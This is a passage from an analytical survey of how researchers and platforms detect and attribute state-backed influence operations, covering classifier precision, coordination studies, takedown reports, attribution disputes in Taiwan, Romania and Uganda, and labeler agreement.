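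According to Twitter's documentation, some of the 26 campaigns could be merged, including three of the Iranian ones. Seckin and colleagues kept them separate and let users decide whether to merge them. A classifier trained on one of those three and tested on another as an "unseen" campaign may therefore be tested on much the same operation it was trained on.

Some of these errors raise a classifier's published score and others lower it, so nobody can correct the score by subtracting a fixed amount. Researchers can reduce some of these errors by comparing accounts over matching periods, as Seckin and colleagues suggest, or by having people inspect a sample of the apparent false positives.

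### Precision when operations are rare

A classifier's precision falls as accounts belonging to operations become rarer, as in the earlier example of 100 operators among a million accounts. About one account in 20 in the combined dataset belongs to an operation, but the share is likely to be far smaller on a real platform.

Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 accounts, of which 1,000 belong to an operation. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary accounts. The classifier finds 900 of the 1,000 operation accounts, but it also flags 1% of the other 999,000, or 9,990 accounts. Precision is 900 divided by 10,890, or about 8%.

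To reach 90% precision with the same recall, the platform could wrongly flag at most 100 ordinary accounts, a false positive rate of about 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

| Accounts checked | In an operation | False positive rate | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 on a platform | 1,000 | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 1,000,000 on a platform | 1,000 | 0.01% | 900 | 100 | 90% |
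| 318,400 in the combined dataset | 15,400 | 1% | 13,860 | 3,030 | 82% |
| 2,000 connected to a known operation | 400 | 1% | 360 | 16 | 96% |

The 1% classifier would have a precision of 82% on the combined dataset and 8% when a platform applied it to a million accounts, and both figures would be correct. The last row of the table, which uses an invented but plausible share, suggests that the same classifier may be quite useful for checking accounts near a known operation and nearly useless for searching a whole platform.

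A false positive rate of 0.01% is also hard to demonstrate. Even if the classifier made no errors, a researcher would need to test it on about 30,000 ordinary accounts to be 95% confident that the true rate was no higher. The average campaign in the dataset has fewer than 12,000 controls. The labels would also have to be extremely accurate. If one control in 1,000 belonged to an unlabeled network, a classifier that made no mistakes could appear to have a false positive rate of 0.1%, ten times the target.

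### Did thirteen states coordinate?

Comparison with control accounts settled a dispute about whether governments run influence operations together. Wang, Li and colleagues reported "intentional, strategic interaction" among operations from thirteen states in *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (2023). They used 84,262 accounts and about 120 million tweets from Twitter's archive. They drew a link whenever an account attributed to one state retweeted, quoted, mentioned or replied to an account attributed to another.

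Besides counting links, the researchers found that for most of the states, cross-border activity peaked at a different time from activity within the state's own operation, which suggested a separate effort. In several states, posts that involved another state's accounts also attracted more likes.

Two cases looked particularly organized. Between Cuba and Venezuela, 118 accounts interacted 6,469 times, and some belonged to named teams with self-declared administrators. In the other, 329 Iranian accounts connected with 54 Russian ones, mostly by retweeting them. Many of the Russian accounts belonged to the Internet Research Agency, and one posed as an unofficial voice of Tennessee Republicans.

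But Wang and colleagues had assumed much of what they set out to show. They treated everything a labeled account did as part of its operation, and every interaction between two states' accounts as coordinated. An Iranian operator who wanted partisan American material could have retweeted the account posing as Tennessee Republicans without knowing that Russians ran it. The Cuban and Venezuelan accounts could have met through ordinary follow-back groups, whose members promise to follow each other. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that Iran might be a passive partner in some of the links, because accounts from other countries were simply retweeting its state news outlets.

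Interactions across states were also rare, at about 36,000 of the 120 million tweets, or 0.03%. A small number can still matter, but the data included no ordinary accounts to show how many to expect by chance. Wang and colleagues suggested that future studies compare the operations with organizations that promote themselves in the usual way.

Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Interaction Patterns*, made a comparison of this kind with the controls from Seckin and colleagues. They looked for five kinds of similarity (shared retweets, links and hashtags, rapid retweets, and similar text) and two kinds of direct interaction, retweets and replies. For the interactions, they gave each account a score for its contact with another state:

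suspiciousness = (r / R) × (r / P)

Here *r* is the number of times the account retweeted or replied to the other state's accounts, *R* is its total number of retweets or replies, and *P* is the number of original posts by the other state's accounts. Suppose the other state's accounts wrote 200 posts and an account retweeted them 10 times. If it made 50 retweets in total, its score is 10/50 × 10/200, or 0.01. If it made 5,000, its score is 0.0001. Dividing by *R* lowers the scores of busy accounts, which will retweet almost anybody occasionally.

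For each pair of states and each kind of behavior, Pantè and colleagues then tested whether the values for operation accounts tended to be higher than those for controls. None of the 197 tests was significant. Egypt and the UAE (treated as one unit) had looked suspiciously close to Qatar in the raw networks, but the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies. The lowest p-value they list is 0.39, for Armenia and Russia.

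In this data, the links that Wang and colleagues counted are no stronger than those between ordinary people who discussed the same subjects. This seriously weakens the original claim that the operations collaborated, which now needs other evidence.

The null result does not show that governments never collaborate. Officials could agree on targets in a meeting and have their staff post separately, which might leave no trace in any of the seven behaviors. The tests also compare whole groups of accounts, so a few collaborators among hundreds of others might barely change the result. Some groups were tiny, such as the 11 operation accounts from Bangladesh.

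Pantè and colleagues also had controls for only seven of the thirteen states, leaving out Saudi Arabia, Serbia, Turkey, Indonesia, Honduras and Uganda. Those seven states form 21 of the original 78 pairs, so most pairs remain untested.

The controls may also have been too strict a comparison. Operation accounts had the higher values in only nine of the 197 tests, when one would expect roughly half if the two groups were alike. One explanation is that Seckin and colleagues had selected the controls for using particular hashtags, which could make them more similar to one another than ordinary users are. In that case, the tests could have missed moderate coordination between states.

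Both studies also accepted Twitter's division of accounts by country. But Twitter had attributed one of the operations jointly to Egypt and the UAE, and both studies treated the two countries as one. Wang and colleagues left out another 5,350 accounts because Twitter had attributed them to Egypt, the UAE and Saudi Arabia together. If those attributions are right, the best evidence of collaboration between states was in the labels, which neither statistical method examined.

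### Courts, leaks and operators

Evidence from outside the platforms can avoid the circularity. The best example is from South Korea, where agents of the National Intelligence Service secretly campaigned on Twitter for Park Geun-hye, the conservative candidate in the 2012 presidential election. According to court records, 30 agents ran 1,008 accounts.

Keller, Schoch and colleagues (2017), in *How to Manipulate Social Media*, grouped these accounts once by activity and once by text. Both analyses produced three groups, which corresponded to several of the agents identified in court. Similar behavior therefore reflected who ran the accounts, and no platform had supplied the labels.

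A later study by Keller, Schoch and colleagues, *Political Astroturfing on Twitter* (2019), explained why such patterns should appear elsewhere. Hired staff care less about the message than their employer does, and the employer can count posts more easily than judge their quality. Staff therefore save effort by posting the same text from several accounts. Disguising the work also takes paid time. This gives researchers a reason, independent of what platforms have removed, to look for copied messages.

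Keller and colleagues found another 921 accounts that were likely part of the operation. They read the accounts' messages and checked whether the accounts still existed, but the court had not identified them. The court's list may well have been incomplete, since prosecutors find only what their investigation reaches.

The same team then applied the method to Twitter's archive. *Coordination patterns reveal online political astroturfing across the world* (Schoch, Keller and colleagues, 2022) reports that an average of 74% of the accounts in each campaign posted the same messages or retweeted the same posts in a coordinated way. Most of the accounts that Twitter had labeled therefore showed a pattern already seen in a court case, which supports the labels in general. The remaining quarter may have been less active members of the campaigns or accounts labeled by mistake.

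The South Korean records cannot confirm a takedown, because the list came from a court, not Twitter. The IRA case comes closer to confirming one. In February 2018, the US Justice Department indicted the IRA and 13 Russians. The indictment quotes an email that an employee sent to a relative in September 2017, the month Facebook announced it had found the IRA's advertisements. She wrote that the FBI had exposed their work and that Americans had believed her posts came from their own people.

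An operator's private admission is strong evidence that Facebook had found a real operation, but it doesn't show that every account on Facebook's list belonged to it. The Senate Intelligence Committee could not independently determine whether they all did, because it relied largely on the companies' data. To check individual labels, researchers would need a list like the South Korean one for an operation that a platform had also removed.

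Leaks can supply that kind of detail. Keller and colleagues point to research that used a Chinese propaganda official's leaked emails to study posts by government employees. Leaks and prosecutions are also selective, because they cover operations where an official was careless, an insider was hostile or a government was willing to prosecute. They are valuable to researchers because their biases differ from those of a platform's detection software.

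### Planted campaigns

Researchers can also create a campaign themselves, so that they know which accounts belong to it. Antonakaki and Ioannidis did this with data from Telegram, a messaging service where channels broadcast to subscribers. They collected 1.07 million messages posted between March and August 2025 by 195 public channels, most of which covered the wars in Gaza and Iran and related politics. They then added fictional channels to the data without publishing anything on Telegram.

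Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested five kinds of detector on campaigns of 5, 10 or 20 channels. A large language model gave every channel the style of a real one and wrote ten ordinary posts a day as cover. The channels also promoted an invented story, such as a rumor about a new humanitarian corridor. The researchers varied the wording, timing and frequency of the posts promoting the story.

| What the detector looks for | Easier campaign | AUC | Harder campaign | AUC |
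|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text | Every channel copies the message | 1.00 | Every channel rewords it | 0.36–0.53 |
| Shared links | Posts carry the same link | 1.00 | No link | Uninformative |
| Synchronized posting | All post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| Similar wording | Reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.86–0.93 | Vague stories without names | 0.74–0.80 |
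| Similar meaning | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One vague campaign post a day | 0.87–0.94 |

A language model can reword posts at almost no cost, so detectors that passed tests on older takedowns may do badly against new campaigns, and researchers could not have found this problem by testing on takedown labels from 2020.

The detector for similar meaning also shows that a classifier can have a good AUC even when few of the channels it ranks as most suspicious belong to a campaign. Its AUC was 0.94 on a quiet campaign whose channels reworded one post a day, but on average only one of the ten channels it ranked most suspicious belonged to the campaign. When the channels also restated the story in their own borrowed styles, the AUC was 0.87 and the top ten usually contained none of them.

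To catch 80% of the channels in that harder campaign, the classifier had to flag 16.6% of the real ones. It wrongly flagged 30% of the "alternative geopolitics" channels and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels and none of the Israeli ones. Some groups were small, so these rates are rough. The channels most likely to be wrongly flagged relayed the same sources as each other.

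Antonakaki and Ioannidis know which channels they added for their invented campaigns, but they have to presume that the real channels were not coordinating. Some state-aligned channels counted as false positives might have been working together, just as some of Twitter's control accounts were spammers. The invented campaigns were also only two weeks old, whereas real operators may spend months building up an account's reputation.

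Simulating the background channels as well would remove the doubt about the real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis simulated 100 Telegram channels, each run by the same language model and based on a real channel's past posts. The detector for similar meaning scored about 0.6 on a simulated campaign like those it had found perfectly in the real data. The simulated channels all reacted to the same news in much the same language, so their typical similarity score was about 40 times higher than the real channels'. The campaign channels also posted more cover material in the simulation, which made them somewhat harder to find.

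The simulation revealed one kind of false positive that a takedown list could hide. When ordinary simulated channels could see the campaign's posts, some began to repeat its story in their own words, and the detector flagged several of them as members. Antonakaki and Ioannidis could count these as errors because they knew which channels had joined the campaign and which had only been persuaded by it.

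## Foreign interference: takedown reports and disputed attributions

The companies' takedown reports are the main public record of who runs influence operations. Each company reports on its own decisions, chooses which cases to include and keeps most of the evidence private. But several companies now publish these reports, so readers can at least compare them.

### Who publishes, and what they leave out

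Meta publishes the fullest descriptions of the networks it removes. In August 2026, it counted 53 networks from Russia, 41 from Iran and 14 from China since its public reporting began. The United States was the most frequent target, followed by Ukraine and France. For each network, Meta usually discloses how many accounts it removed, how many followers they had, how much they spent on advertising and what they posted about. It does not publish login records or most account names, and it notes in its policy that the reports don't cover all of its enforcement.

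People often quote "more than 200" as the number of influence operations that Meta has removed since 2017. Meta's count, which appears on its security page, also includes cyber espionage, mass reporting (abusing the complaint system to get others' accounts removed) and brigading (coordinated harassment). The figure is also old, since Meta was already reporting more than 200 takedowns in December 2022.

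Meta's reports have become less frequent. A list that Meta (2026) updated in May shows quarterly reports until May 2025, none until December, and then a switch to two a year. The August 2026 report is titled "Second Half" but mostly covers the first half of the year.

Twitter once disclosed much more. From October 2018 it published the full posts of accounts that it attributed to states, so outsiders could check at least part of its work. But it hid the names of smaller accounts and did not release its evidence for attributing accounts to a state. In 2022 it replaced the open archive with a program for approved researchers. That program ended after Elon Musk bought the company.

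Google discloses little about each case. A typical entry in its *Influence Operations Bulletin Q2 2026* (2026) gives the number of YouTube channels, their language and what they supported or criticized. One entry covers 157 channels linked to the United States that supported one American party and criticized another, but it identifies neither party. Of the bulletin's 158 entries, 78 give no country of origin.

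Google's closure of 449 channels about domestic politics caused some puzzlement in South Korea. Google closed most of them in May, shortly before the local elections of June 3. 김 (2026), in *구글, 한국 정치 유튜브 449개 폐쇄⋯5월에만 367개*, found no earlier case of this kind in three years of Google's reports. Some of the channels supported the government and others attacked it. Google did not identify the operators or say whether the closures were related to the election, so voters can't tell whether the operators were foreign agents, party workers or people seeking advertising money.

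TikTok announced separate reports on influence operations in May 2024. Most of the operations it had dismantled so far that year came from the same country as their audience, according to The Boston Globe (2024). In September 2025, TikTok (2025) still referred to monthly disclosures. It also reports to the European Union under a code of conduct on disinformation, most recently in *Report March 2026* (2026). TikTok generally estimates where a network operated and whom it targeted, without naming a sponsor.

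AI companies can read the drafts, translations and office paperwork that operators feed into a chatbot, but they usually can't see who reads the result. OpenAI's first report, in May 2024, described five operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial firm in Israel. In February 2026, OpenAI described a ChatGPT user with ties to Chinese law enforcement who had asked for help editing status reports on covert campaigns against the government's critics, documents that a social media platform would not normally see.

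In April 2025, Anthropic reported that a commercial service had used its model, Claude, to manage more than 100 invented personas and decide when each should like, share or comment on a post. Anthropic thought the pattern was consistent with state-backed work but did not confirm who the service's clients were.

| Publisher | What it discloses | What it withholds | Publishing as of |
|---|---|---|---|
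| Meta | Size, followers, spending, targets, tactics, some technical traces | Login records, most account names | August 2026 |
| Google | Number of channels, language, political leaning | Channel names, operators, often the country | July 2026 |
| TikTok | Probable origin, audience, size | Account names, most evidence | March 2026 |
| OpenAI | How operators used its models | Full conversations, users' identities | February 2026 |
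| Anthropic | How operators used its models | Full conversations, users' identities | 2025 |
| Twitter, now X | Full posts of removed accounts | Evidence for naming a state | 2022 |

The companies' findings are not independent. In its August 2026 report, Meta credits OpenAI with the lead to a Russian network that had invented a think tank, the "International Burke Institute," with its own index of national sovereignty. Google credits Meta with a lead on two Hungarian-language websites. If three companies name the same operation, they may all be following up one discovery.

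### Why counts by country mislead

The number of takedowns a company reports for a country depends on how many operations the country runs, what share of them the company finds, what share of those it reports, and what it counts as one operation. Nobody outside Meta knows these shares for its takedowns, so its counts of 53 for Russia and 14 for China could come from equally active countries. If each had run 106 operations, for example, Meta would have found and reported half of the Russian ones and 13% of the Chinese ones.

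The choice of unit can reverse a ranking, as Google's bulletin for the second quarter of 2026 shows.

| Linked to | Entries | YouTube channels closed |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 28 | 2,083 |
| India | 11 | 1,778 |
| Iran | 8 | 13 |
| China | 7 | 9,186 |
| Azerbaijan | 4 | 981 |
| United States | 3 | 277 |
| No country named | 78 | 3,301 |

Russia has the most entries, and China has the most channels, with about half of the total. Iran is second in Meta's all-time count of networks but accounts for 13 of the roughly 18,500 channels Google closed in the quarter. The number of channels is also a poor measure of influence, because an operation that loses its channels quickly may need thousands to reach anyone.

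Operators can also change the network count by reorganizing. When the people behind Doppelganger split their work into several smaller campaigns, Meta had more networks to find and name, even if the same staff did the same amount of work. Each network counts as one regardless of size, although the fake think tank's Pages had about 200 followers and Pages run from France and Spain had 184,200.

Investigators probably focus on countries they already know. They have years of Russian traces to compare new accounts with, and many of their partners look for Russian activity. An operation is more likely to go uncounted if few investigators read its language and nobody has studied the government running it. A country's count may therefore rise only because investigators started looking for its operations.

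These lists include domestic operations as well as foreign ones, so they don't rank foreign threats. In December 2022 Meta listed Russia (34 networks), Iran (29) and Mexico (13) as the top three countries of origin, but the Mexican networks mostly targeted people in Mexico. The latest reports still cover both kinds of operation. Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has one long case study on an early-stage Iranian operation and another on domestic activity in Pakistan.

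### From a location to a sponsor

Attribution can stop at any of several points: the country the operators work from, the operators themselves, the firm that employs them or the client who pays. Each needs different evidence. A news headline that shortens "accounts in Iran" to "Iran" can imply that the Iranian state is responsible when the evidence only shows where the accounts are run from.

In a post that Facebook published with its July 2018 takedown, Alex Stamos listed four kinds of evidence: political motive, coordination with other known activity, the operators' tools and techniques, and technical forensics such as network addresses and payments. He thought companies were poorly placed to judge political motive, because they lack a government's knowledge of what other governments are trying to do.

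Technical evidence is usually the strongest evidence of location, but operators can fake part of it. One Iranian network in Meta's August 2026 report, for example, used only American and Canadian internet addresses. Techniques help connect a new operation to an old one until somebody else copies them. Political motive is the weakest of the four kinds of evidence on its own, since millions of people with no ties to the Russian government agree with some of its positions.

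The wording in Meta's latest report shows how far its investigators got in each case.

| Where the finding stops | Example | How Meta described the operators |
|---|---|---|
| A country | Network aimed at Nigeria and South Africa | Actors in Iran |
| An individual | Network supporting Ukraine's military | A Ukrainian expatriate in Bulgaria |
| A contractor | Network aimed at France, Togo, Iran and others | People in Israel, likely working for several clients |
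| A probable client | Network aimed at France and West and Central Africa | Foreign freelancers, likely working for Russian individuals |
| A named organization | Network aimed at Armenia's election | ANO Dialog, a state-linked Russian organization |

Even the attribution to ANO Dialog, which the Moscow city government founded in 2019, does not fully identify the sponsor, because Meta did not name the official who ordered the work. Meta linked the organization's recent activity to Doppelganger partly because both had outsourced work to the same contractor. A shared contractor would be weak evidence alone. The Israeli contractor probably had several clients, but that would not show that they were working together. Meta could also rely on the US Justice Department, which had already connected ANO Dialog with Doppelganger.

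Meta traced a network aimed at Azerbaijan to Azerbaijanis living in Iran who promoted pro-Iranian and pro-Shia views. Given their location, they could be working for the Iranian state or be believers acting on their own. Google's bulletin includes a similar case of 31 pro-Iranian channels linked to the United Kingdom.

Intelligence agencies try to express uncertainty on a fixed scale. Under the US intelligence community's standards, "likely" means a probability of 55% to 80%, while "high," "moderate" or "low" confidence describes the quality of the evidence behind the judgment. An analyst can therefore judge something likely with low confidence. Meta also writes "likely" and "we assess," but its reports don't define a scale, so nobody can check how often its "likely" judgments are right.

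Attributions can also change. In 2019, researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab concluded with moderate confidence that Iran or an Iran-aligned actor was behind an operation they called Endless Mayfly. More than six years later, Meta updated its attribution of a persistent Iranian operation to the group behind Endless Mayfly. A dataset that copied Meta's first attribution would now be out of date, though the country has not changed.

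### Three definitions of "foreign"

Meta currently defines foreign interference by whether the operators are outside the country they target, which a company with login records can check fairly easily.

The European Union uses a broader concept, "foreign information manipulation and interference" (FIMI). The EU's diplomatic service defines it as a "mostly non-illegal" pattern of manipulative, intentional and coordinated behavior that threatens or could harm a society's values, procedures and political processes. FIMI is therefore a term for analysis and policy, not an offense. The actors may be states or non-state groups, including their proxies inside or outside their own territory. The service's analysts distinguish between outlets that a state openly controls, channels with hidden links to the state, and channels that only behave in line with it. The last group is the most contentious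 because it can include people who sincerely agree with the state.

Singapore's Foreign Interference (Countermeasures) Act of 2021 applies to communication on behalf of a "foreign principal", which can be a government, a political party, a business or an individual foreigner. The home affairs minister can order platforms to block accounts if he suspects activity on behalf of such a principal and thinks an order is in the public interest. He doesn't have to show that the accounts are fake or their posts false. In July 2024 the government used the law to order five platforms to block 95 accounts that it linked to Guo Wengui, an exiled Chinese businessman, over posts about Singapore's change of prime minister.

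The three tests give different answers to the same cases.

| Case | Meta | EU | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local freelancers under false names, secretly paid from abroad | CIB, but not foreign | Foreign, through proxies | Foreign |
| Exiled citizens who run a network of false accounts on their own initiative | Foreign | Depends on the manipulation and the threat | Probably not foreign |
| A local commentator who posts under her own name and hides foreign pay | Probably not CIB | Possibly, if part of a coordinated effort | Foreign |

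The first row is close to a real case. Some operators in the France and Spain network that Meta reported were apparently in the same country as part of their audience, although Meta thinks they worked for Russians. Judged by location, their work aimed at French readers was at least partly domestic. Singapore's test would classify this case correctly if the government could prove who the client was. But the minister can act on suspicion, and a government may find it convenient to suspect its critics of foreign backing. Meta's test gives governments less room to do that.

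### Taiwan and the empty accounts

In November 2026 Taiwan's government gave Meta a list of nearly 2,700 accounts it suspected of belonging to a Chinese campaign to influence the November 28 local elections. AsiaOne's *Taiwan tells Meta thousands of China-linked accounts seek to influence elections* (2026), a Reuters story based on internal government reports and unnamed officials, describes the evidence for two groups of accounts whose combined size is close to that total.

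The larger group had 2,400 accounts on Threads, Meta's text-based network. About 74% gave China as their location, a quarter gave none and 1% gave Russia. They fell into 27 clusters of accounts with similar Chinese names but different numbers, which suggests somebody created them in batches. One official said such accounts often posted about harmless subjects like fortune-telling at first, then began attacking the government and saying they would not vote.

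The smaller group had about 260 accounts. According to the officials, these accounts had spread more than 2,150 AI-generated videos, mostly against politicians and policies of the ruling Democratic Progressive Party. The videos had drawn 2.35 million interactions, an average of about 1,100 each.

Meta removed the accounts and said that its systems had already disabled many of them. But it described them as "low-quality fake accounts," most of which had no followers, and said that none had posted about the election. It did not announce a coordinated inauthentic behavior network. Gleicher said in 2020 that Meta treats lesser inauthentic behavior separately, and it seems to have put the Taiwanese accounts in that category. If so, Meta could remove all 2,700 accounts without adding to its count of 14 Chinese networks.

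Meta's description fits the larger group rather well. Batches of similar names are evidence of mass production, but not of a political client. In August, Meta had described about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts from Pakistan that somebody had probably made to age and use later, and it classed them as fraud. An operation that wanted to pass as Taiwanese would also have good reason not to list China as its location. The government's report concluded that the operators were in "China or Russia," so the clusters did not even show which country they were in.

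On the other hand, an empty account may be held in reserve for later use. The same Meta report describes a Russian network that created Pages months in advance, filled some of them with legitimate news and renamed them all at once shortly before a campaign about Hungary's election. Meta's statement about posts is also hard to reconcile with the smaller group's videos, some of which were plainly election-related because they accused the party's candidate for mayor of Taipei of having been a school bully. Either Meta's statement didn't cover those accounts or one side is wrong about what they posted.

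After the vote, Doublethink Lab, a Taiwanese research group, reported that suspected China-linked Threads accounts had targeted it with thousands of posts. Most of the posts criticized the ruling party, and 100 of the accounts had attracted more than 25 million views, according to CNA's *Suspected China-linked Threads accounts targeted Taiwan polls with thousands of posts* (2026). The report makes it harder to dismiss the whole affair as spam, but it doesn't refute Meta's statement unless both concern the same accounts, and the link to China is still unproven. Meta could settle much of the dispute by publishing the posts it removed, as Twitter used to do.

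### Romania's annulled election

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent who had polled in single digits for most of the campaign, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on November 24, 2024, with about 23% of the vote. He had reported no campaign spending. On December 4 the president declassified intelligence documents about the campaign, and two days later the Constitutional Court annulled the election.

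The documents described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that had become very active in the two weeks before the vote. Nearly 800 of them were created in 2016 but had done almost nothing before those two weeks. One TikTok user had paid about $381,000 in a month to people who promoted Georgescu. Romania's agencies compared the methods with earlier Russian campaigns in Ukraine and Moldova, and thought a state actor was probably involved. But the published pages showed no payment, message or login that connected the TikTok campaign to Moscow.

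TikTok described the activity differently. It reported removing a network of 78 accounts that had promoted Georgescu and had fewer than 2,000 followers in total. It later removed about 27,000 accounts that had used a seller of fake engagement to promote him and a nationalist party. In February 2026 the Republican staff of the US House Judiciary Committee, who were attacking European regulation of platforms, published parts of TikTok's replies to the European Commission. In them, the company said it had found no evidence of a coordinated network of 25,000 accounts associated with Georgescu's campaign.

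TikTok had an interest in finding nothing, since the Commission was investigating whether it had failed to protect the election. The intelligence agencies also had an interest in the outcome, because they had not warned the public before the vote. The two sides' claims conflict less than they seem to, since fake engagement bought from a vendor can involve thousands of accounts, none of which belong to a campaign's own network.

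The best-known later report came from the Romanian outlet Snoop, which wrote in December 2024 that the National Liberal Party, one of Romania's governing parties, had paid for an influencer campaign that ended up helping Georgescu. The influencers described the qualities of a good president without naming anyone, and many comments under their videos named Georgescu. The documents had described this campaign as similar to a Russian one. The party and its agency denied intending to promote him.

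Snoop's reporting removes an important part of the case for Russian direction, but not all of it. In September 2025 Romania's prosecutor general said investigators had found that firms with Russian links were behind part of the online campaign. Meta had also reported a covert network based in Romania, but the operators' location does not show who their client was. The most defensible conclusion is that someone manipulated the campaign on TikTok, that some of the money and work was Romanian, and that the evidence published before the annulment did not establish Russian control.

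The court cited undeclared funding, opaque use of digital technology and unequal treatment of the candidates. All of these would violate Romanian law even if someone in Romania had arranged them, so the decision did not strictly depend on Russian involvement. The Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law, warned the following month that courts should not annul an election on the basis of classified intelligence alone, because nobody could then contest the facts.

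### Uganda blocks Facebook

Days before Uganda's presidential election of January 14, 2021, Facebook removed a network that it linked to the Government Citizens Interaction Center, part of the country's information ministry. The operators had used fake and duplicate accounts to run Pages, impersonate users and make posts look more popular than they were. The Digital Forensic Research Lab had examined some of the activity from outside the company. It published examples of accounts that posted the same text in support of President Yoweri Museveni and of Pages that posed as news outlets.

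The government denied that this was an operation. Museveni's press secretary, who had lost his own account, accused foreign forces of trying to install a puppet leadership by disabling the accounts of ruling-party supporters. Museveni accused Facebook of taking sides and blocked it. The authorities shut down the whole internet on the eve of the vote, and Facebook stayed blocked long after other services returned.

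The public evidence favors Facebook, because an outside group found copied posts and disguised Pages without access to the company's records. But the link to the ministry rests mainly on records that only Facebook has. The takedown may also have removed authentic accounts belonging to real supporters. The press secretary's account was authentic, but that does not show that the network was authentic.

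Under Meta's current rule, the Ugandan network would count as domestic. The government objected to a different kind of foreign interference, in which an American company removes one side's accounts in the week of an election and only outlines its reasons. A democratic government could make the same complaint. But Museveni's response hurt his opponents more than it hurt Facebook, since his main rival, the singer Bobi Wine, relied on the site to broadcast his campaign.

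### Takedowns of Western-linked networks

Facebook and Twitter are American companies, and governments whose networks they remove often say that Western governments go unpunished for the same conduct. Two cases are evidence against the strong version of this claim.

In December 2020 Facebook removed about 100 accounts that it linked to people associated with the French military. The accounts had posed as locals in Mali, the Central African Republic and other African countries. Facebook removed two Russian networks at the same time. Operators of the rival networks had befriended one another's fake accounts, argued in the comments and accused each other of being fake.

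In the summer of 2022, Twitter and Meta removed accounts that had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia. The Stanford Internet Observatory and the research firm Graphika analyzed the accounts in *Unheard Voice* (2022). They found that the accounts used fake personas and invented media outlets, and that most posts got only a handful of likes or retweets. Twitter named the United States and Britain as the presumptive countries of origin. That November, Meta reported links to individuals associated with the US military. By then the Pentagon had ordered a review of its clandestine online work, according to the Washington Post.

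Facebook named a military connection in both cases, though it could have kept quiet about either. Its language was hedged in much the same way as for Russia or Iran: it referred to people associated with a military and did not say that a government had given orders. This is decent evidence that the rule applies to Western states too.

The two public takedowns are not evidence that the platforms apply the rule equally quickly. Some of the American accounts had been active for about five years. In December 2022 The Intercept reported, from internal Twitter records, that the company had given special protection to a list of US military accounts in 2017 and had left some of them up after they concealed their affiliation. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used fake accounts to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines, and that Facebook staff had raised concerns with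 the Pentagon in private. A Russian agency would have been very unlikely to receive a private warning. The takedowns also don't show how many similar networks a company noticed and handled more gently.

The reports from 2026 include more such cases. Google closed 277 channels linked to the United States in the second quarter, although most criticized the country or took sides between its political parties. It also closed 45 channels linked to Denmark that supported the European Union and criticized Russia. Meta removed the pro-Ukrainian network run from Bulgaria and 1,259 accounts from the Israeli contractor, by far the most in any of the report's nine shorter case studies. But Meta published totals only for the three most common countries of origin, so outsiders can't tell how many networks it has traced to the United States or its allies.

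### The closure of the US government's units

Until 2025, several US government agencies tracked foreign influence operations, passed leads to platforms and sometimes attributed the operations in public. The government has since largely withdrawn from this work.

| Date | Unit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Global Engagement Center, State Department | Closed after Congress let its authority lapse |
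| February 2025 | Foreign Influence Task Force, FBI | Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded it |
| February 2025 | Election disinformation staff, Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency | The agency put them on leave |
| April 2025 | The Global Engagement Center's successor office | Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed it |
| August 2025 | Foreign Malign Influence Center | Intelligence director Tulsi Gabbard announced that she would dismantle it |

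The officials who closed these units objected to them mainly on free speech grounds. Foreign operators pose as Americans and repeat what Americans already say, so an agency that looks for them will inevitably watch citizens and sometimes misjudge them. A platform that depends on the government's goodwill may also treat a tip as an order. Critics of the units often cite October 2020, when Twitter blocked and Facebook limited a New York Post story based on Hunter Biden's laptop. The FBI had been warning platforms to expect hacked material before the election. It already had the laptop and knew it was genuine, but did not tell the platforms. Rubio accused the State Department's office of spending millions of dollars to silence Americans, and Gabbard called the intelligence center redundant.

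Defenders of the units reply that this justifies stricter rules on contact with platforms, not abolishing the work. A company can see where an account logs in, but only a government is likely to have a source inside the firm running the account. The agencies could also act quickly. On November 1, 2024, four days before the presidential election, three of them announced that Russian influence actors had made a video in which a supposed Haitian immigrant claimed to have voted several times in Georgia. The state's election officials had already called the video fake, but they could not have established on their own who made it.

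In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court did not decide whether the earlier contacts with platforms were constitutional, because it ruled that the plaintiffs could not show that the government was responsible for the harm they complained of. The free-speech argument is stronger against agencies that flagged Americans' posts than against the intelligence center, which mainly analyzed what foreign governments did.

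Nobody has measured how the closures affected detection. Google's bulletins provide limited evidence, because they credit outside leads. *TAG Bulletin* (Huntley, 2022) credited the FBI with leads for a takedown. The bulletin for the second quarter of 2026 credits the Digital Forensic Research Lab twice and Meta once, but no government. However, an agency may pass on a lead without wanting credit. Cooperation has not ended altogether, since Meta still worked with the Justice Department against fraud in 2026.

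## Disagreement between labelers in different countries

Taiwan's government and Meta had different interests, and probably different evidence, when they disagreed about the same accounts. The annotators researchers recruit to label examples usually have less at stake and all see the same material. They still disagree a lot, but differences between countries explain less of this disagreement than one might expect.

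### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest way to measure agreement is to count how often two annotators choose the same label. This works badly for rare categories. If an annotator in Brazil and another in Poland check whether the same 100 accounts belong to an influence operation, and both nearly always answer "no", they will agree on most of the accounts whatever they are looking at.

| | Poland: operation | Poland: ordinary | Total |
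|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: operation | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Brazil: ordinary | 5 | 88 | 93 |
| Total | 7 | 93 | 100 |

The two labelers agree on 90 of the 100 accounts, but 88 of those are accounts that neither labeler flagged. Of the 12 accounts that at least one of them flagged, they agree on only 2.

*Cohen's kappa* compares the observed agreement, P₀, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

κ = (P₀ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

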